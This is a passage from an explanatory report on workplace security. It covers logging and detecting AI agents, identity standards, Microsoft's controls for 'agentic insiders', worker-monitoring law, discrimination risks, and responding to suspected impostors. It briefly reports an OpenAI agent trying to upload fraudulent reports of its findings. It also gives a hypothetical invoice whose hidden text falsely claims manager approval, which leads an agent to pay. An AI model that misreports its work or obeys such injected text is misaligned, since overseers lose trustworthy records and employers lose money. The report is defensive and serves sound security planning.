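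The log should record completed and refused requests, along with the instructions and documents the agent was working from. Privacy rules apply to these materials because they may contain employees' messages and personal details. The services the agent uses should write the log. The agent's own summary can't replace it, since one of OpenAI's agents tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Dargan recommends keeping the record outside the agent's reach and allowing additions but no changes. In a February survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and agents, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

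Somebody then has to read the records. The owner can look at refusals every week, check a sample of completed actions against the task, and remove any permission the agent hasn't used for a month. A person can't read every line of a busy agent's records, so software should flag new payees, sudden jumps in volume and payments with no matching order.

A short-lived token expires on its own when the task ends, but permanent keys, scheduled jobs, refresh tokens (which let a program obtain new access tokens) and any password the agent has saved in its notes do not. Some services check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so a token may keep working for a few minutes after the employer revokes it. The employer should test afterwards that the old credentials fail.

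### Finding an undeclared agent in a person's account

These steps do nothing about an agent that an employee has quietly allowed to use their login. The employer can look for signs of one in the account's activity, though each sign has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Opening 40 customer records in a minute and writing a different note on each | A macro or a bulk-editing tool |
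| Parallel sessions | Editing two documents in the same second | Software that synchronises files |
| Browser and network traits | A Mac user's account appears on a Linux computer set to UTC | A virtual desktop |
| Missing declaration | Automated activity with no registered agent behind it | An approved script that nobody registered |

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured how well browser traits and behaviour distinguish agents from people. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, each made 1,000 visits, and 56 undergraduates made 546 in total. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

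Typing was one of the clearest differences between the agents and the students. Three agents typed by default, averaging 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the students typed far more slowly and less evenly. Three other agents pasted their text. Claude for Chrome filled in fields without keystrokes until the researchers told it to type. The agents also scrolled in jumps. The classifier used behaviour alone and reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.999 out of 1.

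Browser traits alone gave a score of 0.82. An agent that runs on someone's own computer mostly reports that computer's screen size, fonts and processor, so on an employee's laptop it would look much like the employee's usual browser. Agents that run in a data centre are easier to notice. ChatGPT Agent, for example, sometimes reported that it was on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

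Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents, while the researchers' classifier caught all seven. But the classifier was trained on those same agents, and newer ones may type and scroll more like people.

The test also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. With both kinds of trait, the classifier made no mistakes, but the test set contained only about 109 human visits. A classifier that wrongly flags as many as 27 of every 1,000 honest workers could still make no errors in a sample that small. The true rate could be even higher, because the same few students supplied all the visits.

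Ordinary automation scripts are likely to cause errors because the classifier has to put each one into one of eight categories, seven for the agents and one for humans. One of the agents, Skyvern, controls its browser with Playwright, which software testers also use, so an approved test script could scroll the same way. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) covers Playwright and two similar tools alongside AI agents, including "stealth" versions of some programs. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds the timing of network traffic and how a program sets up its connections. An employer can record network traits like these without capturing keystrokes.

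People who use accessibility tools could also trigger an alert. Dictation software enters whole phrases at once, and screen reader users navigate by keyboard and may leave no mouse trail. The results for 56 students don't give a false positive rate for these users, so an employer should test any detector with volunteers who use such tools before relying on it. Otherwise, the employer may question people because of a disability.

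#### Why a missing declaration proves little

Agents can identify themselves to websites using Web Bot Auth, a method in which the agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key and the website checks the signature. The method is voluntary, as Wang and colleagues note, so it can't expose an agent whose operator doesn't use it.

Few agents identify themselves in a way that websites can check. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, Arkose Labs judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate, but 97.7% of those carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. A website that blocked every undeclared agent would therefore have turned away legitimate sessions that made up about three-quarters of all agent sessions.

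Arkose Labs has an interest in these figures. It sells a product that judges an agent's intent from its behaviour instead of its identity, and the product is more attractive if most legitimate agents don't identify themselves. "Legitimate" is also the company's own classification. The sessions come from traffic to its customers' websites, so the percentage doesn't measure how many of an employer's staff use undeclared agents.

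Unlike a website dealing with its visitors, an employer can require every agent its staff use to have a registered identity. When it finds signs of an undeclared agent, it should ask the employee what was running and offer to register any agent involved. Blocking the account on these signs alone would lock out some people who were only using a macro.

### Standards and their status

Most of the technical parts already exist. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published OAuth's main extensions for delegation before agents became common at work. The remaining work is mostly applying them to agents in the same way everywhere.

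| Work | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (IETF) | A token that identifies both the person and the agent | Published in 2020 |
| OAuth resource indicators (IETF) | A token limited to a particular service | Published in 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (IETF) | Detailed permissions, such as a payee and an amount | Published in 2023 |
| CIBA (OpenID Foundation) | Approval on the employee's own device | Published in 2021 |
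| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | The user's consent to a particular agent | Proposal |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed requests that identify an agent to a website | In development, built on a published IETF standard |

NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines deal with identifying people. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper and asked for comments on a project to show how companies could apply existing standards to AI agents. The concept paper sets no requirements, so a supplier can't meaningfully claim that its agents comply with it.

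*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three tokens: one for the user, one describing the agent, and a delegation token. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and includes an expiry time or a way to revoke it. A service could then check that a particular person had knowingly authorised a particular agent, even if the agent came from another company. The proposal works only if services accept the tokens and users keep their signing keys safe.

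Proof of personhood lets people show that they are not software. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed one version in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person one credential, and the holder can prove to a website that they have it without revealing who they are. This could help a freelance platform, because an operator who runs a dozen personas would need a dozen people's credentials.

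It would help an employer less, because an employer needs to know which person it has hired and these credentials are designed to keep their holders anonymous. A facilitator could rent out his credential, as facilitators already do with passports and accounts, and an employee could sign in with a genuine credential and then leave an agent to do the work. People who can't get a credential might also lose access to work.

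### Microsoft's measures against the "agentic insider"

Microsoft has built many of these steps into its own products. On 19 October 2026 it announced controls for what it calls the "agentic insider" in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, a post by its head of identity and network access (Abdo, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026), the aims are to know about more of a company's agents, limit what they can reach and adapt protection as risks change.

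*Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes Microsoft software that can find 60 types of agent on employees' computers, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and give them identities. Each agent then gets a risk score, which rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the system may restrict the agent to read-only access. It can also hold serious actions until a person approves them and, at the highest scores, isolate or stop the agent.

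Another feature, Dynamic Permissions, gives an agent only the permissions it needs for a single task, and only while the task lasts. The agent never gets more authority than the person it works for, though that still allows a lot if the person is an administrator. Microsoft has also introduced "Guardian Agents", which investigate when another agent's risk score changes and can contain that agent without waiting for a person. Guardian Agents need their own owners, limits and logs, because one that acts in error could stop the company's payroll.

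Dynamic Permissions was still in preview on 17 November, according to *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026). The same day, Microsoft (2026) announced previews of temporary privileged access and ready-made access policies for agents.

The controls may also miss agents that act on an employee's behalf. According to a setup guide by the security company PowerDMARC, when an agent works with the permissions of a user who has signed in to it, Microsoft's access policy applies to the user, so a rule that blocks high-risk agents doesn't take effect. Such a rule could fail to block Maria's invoice agent. The guide describes a preview version of the rule, so an employer should test whether its own version behaves the same way.

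A buyer should also ask how often the risk score stops agents that are working properly, because an agent stopped halfway through a payment run leaves suppliers unpaid.

### What a valid identity does not show

Even a perfect record of who authorised an agent doesn't show that the agent is doing what its owner intended. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) separates containment, which limits and monitors what an agent can do, from alignment, which concerns the agent's aims. Credentials and permissions belong to containment. According to Riley, Hayete Gallot, Microsoft's security chief, wrote in October that future controls should explain why an agent acts.

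Suppose a supplier whose bank details are on file sends Maria's agent a $4,900 invoice for goods it never delivered, with hidden text claiming that a manager has approved it. The agent pays, and the company loses the money even though nothing in the identity system has failed. The token is genuine, the amount is under the limit, and the log correctly identifies Maria, the agent and the task. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the invoice against a purchase order and a delivery record that the agent can't edit, and refuse to pay if either is missing.

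## Keeping worker monitoring lawful and proportionate

Monitoring staff can invade their private lives, a risk that does not arise for an AI agent even if the employer logs everything it does. Nearly all the people an employer monitors for signs of an impostor are honest, and the records can reveal who is ill, wants another job or has joined a union. Automated tools for managing staff are already common. In an OECD survey, more than 70% of managers said their firms used at least one to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees, according to the civil-liberties group CDT (2025).

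### What each kind of monitoring adds and reveals

| Kind of monitoring | What it adds to detection | What it reveals about honest workers | Less intrusive substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device inventory | Remote-control hardware and software | Usually little, though it can reveal a hearing aid or other assistive device | Alerts for a short list of devices and programs |
| Login location | Foreign or shared addresses | Trips and nights away from home | Recording the country, and checking the full address only after an alert |
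| Working hours | Work on another continent's schedule, or by several people | Childcare, insomnia, religious observance | Recording only unusually long sessions |
| Web history | Logins under several names | Health, politics, debts, job hunting | Blocking unapproved remote-access tools and recording only the blocked attempts |
| Keystrokes | Typing delays, or typing by software | Passwords, private messages, possibly a tremor | Measuring connection delay without recording typing |
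| Screen capture | A picture of what somebody did | Anything on the screen, including other people's messages | Logs of the files and systems the account opened |
| Webcam | Whether the person hired is present | The worker's home, family and health | A scheduled live call with a blurred background |
| Biometrics | A link between the account and the verified person | A face or fingerprint that the worker can't replace after a leak | A security key that stores the fingerprint itself, so the employer never holds a copy |

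Device inventories offer the best balance between detection and privacy. They can find a KVM-over-IP device directly, and they reveal little about anyone who doesn't own one. Screen capture collects a great deal of private material and may reveal nothing about who is typing, because an impostor who does the assigned work produces much the same images as an honest colleague.

The substitutes have gaps. Recording only the country won't expose a laptop farm in the country where the worker claims to be, and a facilitator can attend a scheduled call. The substitutes are still a reasonable starting point because the employer can look more closely once it has a reason to.

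### The European tests

European limits on monitoring workers come partly from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds 46 states, including all EU members and the United Kingdom. A state can breach Article 8 by failing to protect workers' privacy from a private employer.

The leading case concerned a Romanian sales engineer called Bărbulescu. His employer, which had forbidden personal use of its equipment, monitored his Yahoo Messenger account, obtained messages to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, according to the court's *Surveillance at workplace* (2022). The ban on personal use didn't decide the case, because "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private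 social life in the workplace to zero".

The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* lists the six factors that the judgment gave national courts to consider. The right-hand column below suggests how an employer looking for impostors could satisfy each one.

| Factor | What the employer could do |
|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | Name the records it collects and say when it may read content |
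| Extent and intrusiveness | Collect device names from everyone, but not messages |
| Legitimate reasons, especially for reading content | Write down the general risk, and the evidence against a particular person before opening that person's messages |
| Less intrusive alternatives | Try a live conversation or an identity check first |
| Consequences for the worker and use of the results | Keep security records out of performance reviews |
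| Safeguards | Limit who can see the records, and let workers challenge them |

Necessity and proportionality are separate tests. Monitoring is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work, and disproportionate if it works but intrudes on workers' privacy more than the risk justifies. Telling workers about the monitoring isn't enough to meet either test. In its questions and answers on the case, the European Court of Human Rights (2020) adds that an employer shouldn't be able to read the content of messages unless it has warned the worker beforehand that it might.

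The European Court of Human Rights has accepted secret monitoring in narrow circumstances. In *López Ribalda*, a Spanish supermarket secretly filmed staff because it reasonably suspected serious theft and had suffered large losses. The Grand Chamber found no violation in 2019, even though Spanish law required notice. In *Köpke*, an earlier German case, the filming lasted two weeks and covered only the area around a cash desk, and few people saw the recordings. An employer with strong evidence against one remote worker could cite these cases to defend a short, secret investigation, but not to defend secretly recording every remote worker in case one is an impostor.

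A Portuguese case shows why it helps to use only the relevant part of a record. A medical representative lost his job over data from a GPS tracker in his company car. He knew about the tracker, and the national court had relied only on the distances he drove, which were enough to check his expenses. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. By the same reasoning, an employer checking whether someone works in the agreed country doesn't need to examine where they spend their weekends.

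The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also directly requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring, collect only the data their purpose requires, and assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to endanger people's rights. Consent is usually a weak basis because few workers feel free to refuse their employer. Employers need an additional justification to identify someone by their face or fingerprint.

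### French fines and the Amazon appeal

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applied these rules to remote workers in December 2024, when it fined a real-estate company €40,000. The company used monitoring software from September 2021 to October 2022, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work*. The software recorded the websites and programs employees used and took regular screenshots, as PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025) describes. The software also registered inactivity when someone didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes.

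Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that two cameras continuously recorded picture and sound in the company's work and recreation areas. The company had not assessed the risks beforehand, and several people shared the administrator account. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the company's monitoring software timed visits to websites the company had labelled productive or unproductive, and that the CNIL considered the system a breach of the rule against collecting more data than necessary. An employer that took regular screenshots to find impostors would have a more serious purpose than measuring productivity, but it would still have to explain why access logs weren't enough.

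In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over data from the handheld scanners its workers carry, as CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and reversed much of the CNIL's reasoning, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

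| What Amazon recorded | CNIL | Council of State |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart | Unlawful | Lawful, because it finds storage errors and doesn't force workers to keep a certain pace |
| A scanner idle for more than ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful, because it ignores shorter pauses and legal breaks |
| Interruptions of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful, because it covers only the time just before and after breaks |
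| All indicators, kept for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful, because Amazon didn't show that it needed each one for so long |

The ruling helps employers that use a narrow alert for a specific purpose more than it helps those that track inactivity in offices. An idle scanner during a scanning task probably means the task has stopped, while an office worker who isn't touching a mouse may be reading or talking to a customer. But the CNIL fined the real-estate company a year before the Council of State ruled, so a court might now be more lenient about parts of that case too.

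The CNIL is firmer on cameras, and in 2025 it punished 16 organisations for breaking the rules on filming employees. Its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) says that permanent filming is unlawful without exceptional circumstances, such as a specific security problem. An employer that required remote staff to keep their webcams on all day would struggle to meet that standard. One company was fined €100,000 for hidden cameras because it couldn't show that they were temporary and proportionate, according to Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025). IAPP's *CNIL issues 10 consolidated penalties to public, private entities* reports that the CNIL has also penalised employers for tracking company vehicles during drivers' breaks.

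### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The ban covers job interviews and work done online. It has an exception for medical and safety purposes. However, the European Commission's guidelines limit safety to protecting life and health and exclude fraud prevention, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. An employer therefore can't use software that scores applicants for nervousness or shame and defend it as a way to catch impostors. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the ban binds employers that use such systems as well as the companies that sell them.

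A deepfake detector that looks for errors in the image doesn't infer emotions, so the ban shouldn't affect it. Software that infers emotions from written text is also outside the ban. But the law firm Freshfields counts keystroke patterns as biometric data, and on that reading an employer can't use AI to infer stress from the way someone types.

Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines ban software that claims to detect an intention to deceive. Freshfields reads them as banning systems that infer intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unclear. An employer has little reason to risk using such software. The Act cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition, and an honest applicant may look tense just from being interviewed.

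The Act also bans some AI systems that predict crimes from a person's profile. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* say this ban generally doesn't cover private companies that assess risks to protect their own interests. The closest example in the guidelines involves customers, so applying it to staff is an inference. An employer that used nationality in a risk score could still break discrimination law.

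Other workplace AI is legal but "high-risk", which brings extra duties. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), draft Commission guidelines put systems that monitor or evaluate workers in this group, and systems that profile individuals can't use the Act's exemption for minor tools. Software that ranks employees by insider-threat risk would probably count as high-risk.

Employers will have to arrange human oversight of such systems and inform workers about them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* explains that they will also have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warns employers not to treat the delay as a pause. The emotion ban still applies, and so does the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions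 with serious effects on a person. Spanish and Portuguese employers must already inform workers or their representatives about workplace algorithms.

### Monitoring under US law

American employers have more freedom to monitor workers. In a 1993 case against Nissan, a California appeal court decided that employees had no reasonable expectation of privacy in personal emails on the company's system, although Bărbulescu won on similar facts.

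The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting phone calls and electronic messages in transit, but it has exceptions that cover much workplace monitoring. An employer may intercept a message if one party to it consents, and many employers obtain consent through a policy that staff sign. Another exception covers some equipment used in the ordinary course of business. Courts have read this exception to mean that a manager listening to a sales call should generally hang up once the call turns out to be personal.

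A companion law, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages stored by a service but lets the provider of that service read them, so an employer can usually search its own email system. The Act gives the employer no general right to open a worker's private Gmail account, even if the worker stayed signed in on the company laptop. Some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. An employer that secretly records a suspicious video call could therefore break state law while complying with federal law.

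State laws add duties of their own:

| State | What the employer must do | Penalty or date |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Give written notice of electronic monitoring when hiring, and get the worker's acknowledgement | $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 |
| Connecticut | Give written notice, except in some investigations of suspected illegal conduct | $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 |
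| Delaware | Give notice daily, or once with the worker's acknowledgement | $100 for each violation |
| Illinois, on biometrics | Explain the purpose and get a written release before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face or hand geometry | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 for reckless or intentional violations |
| Illinois, on AI | Tell workers when it uses AI in employment decisions, and avoid discriminatory effects | In force since January 2026 |
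| California, on automated decisions | Give notice and access, and usually let people opt out or appeal to a human | Existing users have until 1 January 2027 |

Overlooking the Illinois biometric law can cost a company the most because individuals can sue. A company that scanned the faces of 500 Illinois applicants without a release could owe $500,000 for negligence alone. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery, however many times the employer scanned them. The law doesn't list typing rhythm as a biometric, so it may not cover a typing check that meets the EU's definition.

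California adopted its rules in September 2025 for businesses covered by its main privacy law. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions such as hiring, suspension and dismissal. A decision with human review falls outside the rules only if the reviewer understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. An analyst who approves every alert without reading it doesn't meet that standard. Covered employers must also assess the risks of using automated systems to draw conclusions about workers they systematically observe.

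Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who organise or discuss their pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on that activity or make workers believe it is doing so. Employers may generally keep ordinary security logs, but they may not increase monitoring because staff have started to organise. The National Labor Relations Board has required employers to bargain with an existing union before installing hidden cameras. The Board's chief lawyer proposed stricter limits on electronic monitoring in 2022, but a successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

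At the end of 2026, an American employer may monitor a company laptop fairly freely if it gives notice, but some states have tighter rules on biometrics, recorded conversations and automated decisions. An international company could apply European limits everywhere, which would be simpler to run and would usually protect American workers better than their own law. It would still need the notices and releases that American laws require.

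### When screening becomes discrimination

The best-known impostors are North Korean and often pose as Chinese or American, so a careless search for impostors will affect honest people of East Asian origin most. Sanctions can forbid an employer from paying a particular person, but they don't entitle it to reject applicants with Korean names.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions based on national origin or race, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids discrimination by citizenship status. Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that an investigation that disproportionately targets a protected group can break these laws even if the employer's concern about fraud is genuine.

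The immigration law also restricts how an employer checks the right to work. A new employee may choose which of the acceptable documents to show for Form I-9, the government form that records the check. An employer may not ask for more documents than the form requires, insist on a particular one or repeat the check without a proper reason. The FBI's suggestion to require a US passport is therefore risky to follow as written. An employer can avoid the problem by keeping its identity check separate from Form I-9, accepting several kinds of proof and applying the same check to everyone in comparable jobs.

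Accent is also a poor criterion. American employers may consider an accent when it seriously interferes with doing the job, but a non-local accent doesn't by itself show that it does. Screening by accent would also miss many impostors, because facilitators often speak perfect local English.

Seemingly neutral checks that depend on video quality can disadvantage some ethnic groups. Suppose a deepfake detector works badly on darker skin or slow connections, and as a result passes 95% of applicants from one ethnic group but 75% of those from another. The second group's pass rate is 79% of the first's. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination. The employer would then have to show that the check was necessary for the job, and might still lose if a fairer check would have worked as well. An executive order in April 2025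 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

European law uses the similar idea of indirect discrimination, which covers neutral rules that put people of a particular ethnic origin, or disabled people, at a disadvantage without good reason. A requirement to stay on camera could disadvantage someone with a facial disfigurement or an anxiety disorder in this way. Welling and colleagues list refusal to appear on camera as an objective indicator of fraud. It is objective only in that everyone can agree the refusal happened, and the employer still has to ask why and offer another way to prove identity.

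Welling and colleagues advise employers to record the facts behind every step, such as mismatched documents or an unauthorised remote-access program, and to apply the same procedure to workers in similar jobs. Employers can check for bias by imagining the same evidence about an employee called Smith. If they would not have opened a case on Smith, the worker's name or accent has probably influenced the decision.

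Screening can also hurt people whose identities were stolen. When they apply for a job, a background check may list an employer they never worked for, making them look like the impostor. Before deciding, the hiring company should show the applicant the conflicting record and let them prove their identity in person. In the United States, federal law already requires employers to give applicants a copy of an outside background report before rejecting them because of it.

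### How monitoring affects honest workers

A 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people to study electronic performance monitoring. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring was associated with more stress whatever form it took, but workers had better attitudes where employers were open about it and monitored less invasively.

A separate meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar, also from 2022, reached similar conclusions.

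| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | +0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | +0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means roughly that the average monitored worker is more stressed than 59% of unmonitored workers, where 50% would mean no difference. Monitoring may not cause all of this difference, because the meta-analyses include surveys, and an employer might install monitoring because the workplace is already tense or because people have been breaking rules.

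Experiments can separate these explanations. Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a set of tasks, told half of them that they were being monitored electronically, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers suggest that people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct, and they found that this was less of a problem when workers felt fairly treated. A one-off task in a study differs greatly from a job that somebody wants to keep, so the result is better evidence that surveillance can backfire than of how often it does.

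In 2024 Schlund and Zitek published four experiments that compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by people. Participants felt less autonomy and complained more under AI monitoring. In one experiment, participants supposedly monitored by AI also came up with fewer ideas for a theme park. Participants objected less when they believed the system would help them improve rather than judge them.

The best evidence in favour of monitoring comes from restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions, such as a waiter cancelling a bill after the customer had paid. Identifiable theft fell by about 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because staff put more effort into serving customers. The software looked for specific signs of theft in sales records the restaurants already kept, without filming the waiters or reading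 their messages.

Studies of ordinary staff suggest that an employer shouldn't expect broad monitoring to improve work enough to cover its cost, and that being open about monitoring and limiting it to a narrow purpose reduce the harm. These studies can't show whether monitoring deters impostors, who have more to hide and may have a quota to meet.

### The case for broad monitoring and the reply

Security teams have good reason to want extensive records, because they can't know in advance which details will matter or recover details that nobody recorded. Huntress's August reconstruction, for example, depended on device names that Windows had already stored.

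Besides data theft and extortion, an employer that misses an impostor risks lost clients and regulatory penalties, according to Fisch and colleagues. When they wrote, US authorities had not taken action against any company that hired such workers unknowingly, but they warn that companies with poor compliance programmes could face criminal liability. They recommend analysing logins, auditing payrolls for people who don't exist and writing a right to audit company systems into employment contracts. Monitoring everybody is also fairer in one respect, because the employer can't pick which workers to watch by their surnames.

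Civil-liberties advocates can answer that the same monitoring harms some workers more than others. Keystroke records reveal more about someone with a tremor, and webcam checks intrude more on someone who works in a shared bedroom. In the invented company of 10,000 remote workers, recording every screen exposes 9,995 honest people to find 5 impostors. Workers can't realistically refuse, and managers may later use the recordings to judge productivity or find out who spoke to a journalist.

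A large archive of screenshots is also a security risk, because it would hold passwords, customer data and private messages in one place, and an impostor working as a system administrator might be able to open it. The CNIL found shared administrator accounts at the real-estate company and shared access to the camera system at Amazon, both of which would have made it hard to tell who had viewed what.

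The two sides disagree less about device and access records than about content. The strongest technical evidence in the Huntress cases came from the names of connected hardware, which reveal little about honest workers. No comparable evidence shows that reading everyone's messages or recording every screen finds impostors whom checks of device and access records miss. Until someone produces that evidence, the security case supports collecting a few narrow types of records from all workers, but not the content of their messages or screens.

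### A design that protects the company and its workers

An employer can check everyone lightly and use intrusive methods only on people it has specific evidence against. The periods below are suggestions, and national law may require shorter or longer ones.

| Record | Whose | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of connected devices and remote-access programs | Everyone's | 12 months |
| Sign-in times, countries and files opened | Everyone's | 6 months |
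| Full internet addresses | Everyone's | 30 days, unless an alert needs them |
| Result of each identity check | Everyone's | While the person works there |
| Facial scan from an identity check | Everyone's, if the law allows it | Delete after the comparison |
| Messages, web history or screen images | Only a named person's, in an open case | Until the case and any appeal end |

All staff in comparable jobs should go through the same identity and hardware checks, including those the manager already trusts. Some checks are very light. For example, Fisch and colleagues suggest asking a new employee to read out the laptop's serial number to confirm that they have it. A facilitator sitting next to the laptop could read it out too, but the check takes a minute and reveals nothing private.

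Before anyone reads the content of a worker's messages or files, the security team should write down what it suspects, the evidence, which records it wants and why a conversation or identity check wouldn't be enough. The people who approve restrictions on the worker's access should also approve the search and set its dates and search terms. For example, a suspicion that someone has shared meeting passwords may justify searching for those passwords, but not reading a year of messages to colleagues.

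#### Alerts without names

Analysts usually don't need a worker's name to judge a first alert. The software can replace the name with a code, so that the analyst sees "worker 4821 connected a PiKVM nine days after starting". A privacy officer or someone in HR holds the list that links codes to names, and reveals a name only after recording the reason. The analyst can use the job category to clear an IT technician without learning the person's name, and can't be influenced by a foreign surname.

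Replacing names with codes is pseudonymisation, which is weaker than anonymity, and the GDPR still treats the data as personal. In a team of three, the job title and start date may identify the person, and a login from Seoul may suggest the nationality that the code was supposed to hide. The security team also needs a faster process for emergencies, such as cutting off the coded account at once and finding out the name afterwards.

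#### How long to keep records

An employer that keeps records only briefly and discovers an impostor after 18 months will have lost the sign-in records from the first year. Keeping everything for longer would help in that rare case but would intrude on every other worker's privacy, so it makes sense to delete the most revealing records first and keep device names longest.

The ruling went against Amazon because it kept every productivity indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed each one. The ruling doesn't set a general 31-day limit, but an employer should be able to explain each retention period in a sentence. Once the AI Act's six-month rule for high-risk systems applies, it will cover the logs that the system generates. Employers needn't keep screenshots or messages for six months because of it.

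Employers can compare new identity documents with earlier ones by keeping document numbers, issue dates and file details in a restricted store. They can delete the full images once the person has passed an in-person check.

#### Consulting workers and hearing appeals

French employers must consult the works council, a body of elected staff representatives, before they monitor employees' activity. Even where the law doesn't require it, consultation can reveal innocent explanations for unusual activity before the system starts raising alerts. For example, night staff can explain their hours, and people who use dictation software can say what their typing records will look like. The employer can describe the kinds of records it collects without publishing the exact alert thresholds, which impostors could use to avoid detection.

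Workers' representatives should regularly see the employer's figures on how many alerts there were, what came of them, and how often someone read content. If a kind of monitoring produces a year of false alarms and no confirmed cases, the representatives have good grounds to ask the employer to switch it off. If the employer answers that real cases are rare, it should have to show that the method can find one by planting test cases.

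An employer that places restrictions on a worker should tell them what the evidence is as soon as doing so wouldn't endanger the investigation. The worker should be able to respond to someone who took no part in the original decision, has access to the underlying records and can reverse the decision. If the worker is cleared, the employer should restore their access, pay any lost wages, correct their file and tell everyone who heard the suspicion that it was wrong. The worker should still be able to go to court, a right the Council of Europe says employees must have when an employer has monitored their communications.

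## Responding to a suspected impostor or a misbehaving agent

When an employer has enough evidence to open a case on a worker, it has to act in the right order, because it can't undo a step that warns an impostor.

### Preserving evidence and limiting access

The security team should first copy the records that bear on the case, including sign-ins, connected devices, files opened, payroll changes, identity documents and the laptop's delivery address. It should store the copies where the worker can't reach them, which is harder if the worker is a system administrator. The team also has to stop routine processes that can destroy evidence about this worker. Automatic deletion may remove full internet addresses after 30 days, and the usual procedure for leavers may wipe the laptop remotely as soon as HR closes the account.

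Microsoft advises keeping the response within a small, trusted group, since a colleague may be helping the impostor or may be another false identity run by the same operator. The group needs a lawyer and someone from HR from the start. Welling and colleagues suggest that a lawyer supervise the security investigation, because a careless one can lead to a claim for discrimination, defamation, unpaid wages or wrongful dismissal.

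The group then works out what the worker could damage. Microsoft's list includes the worker's own account, shared accounts, suppliers and any staff the worker can influence. The company can often reduce the worker's access without drawing attention, for instance by giving the next software release to another engineer.

The live identity check comes next, in person if possible. Beforehand, the security team should prepare to cut off all access within minutes, in case the worker starts deleting files. To cut off access, the team has to end every open session, cancel the worker's VPN access and code-repository keys, and change any shared passwords the worker knew. Resetting the worker's own password isn't enough, because after a login, a website stores a session cookie in the browser that keeps the user logged in without re-entering the password. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting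 Data Extortion* (2025) warns that impostors could collect these cookies and use them to work from other devices.

### Cutting access too early or too late

An employer that cuts access at the first suspicion may remove one impostor and warn the others, which is why Microsoft cautions against premature action. An operator with a second account at the company can use it to delete evidence or keep working. The employer may also lose the laptop before anyone has examined it, and if the worker is honest, the employer has harmed someone for using a VPN or a travel router.

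Watching a suspected impostor for longer can reveal more. Nisos' investigation of the operative it hired took roughly three months and uncovered a network of at least 20 people, according to NBC News. But an ordinary employer, which hasn't set up the laptop as a trap, would leave its code and customers exposed that whole time.

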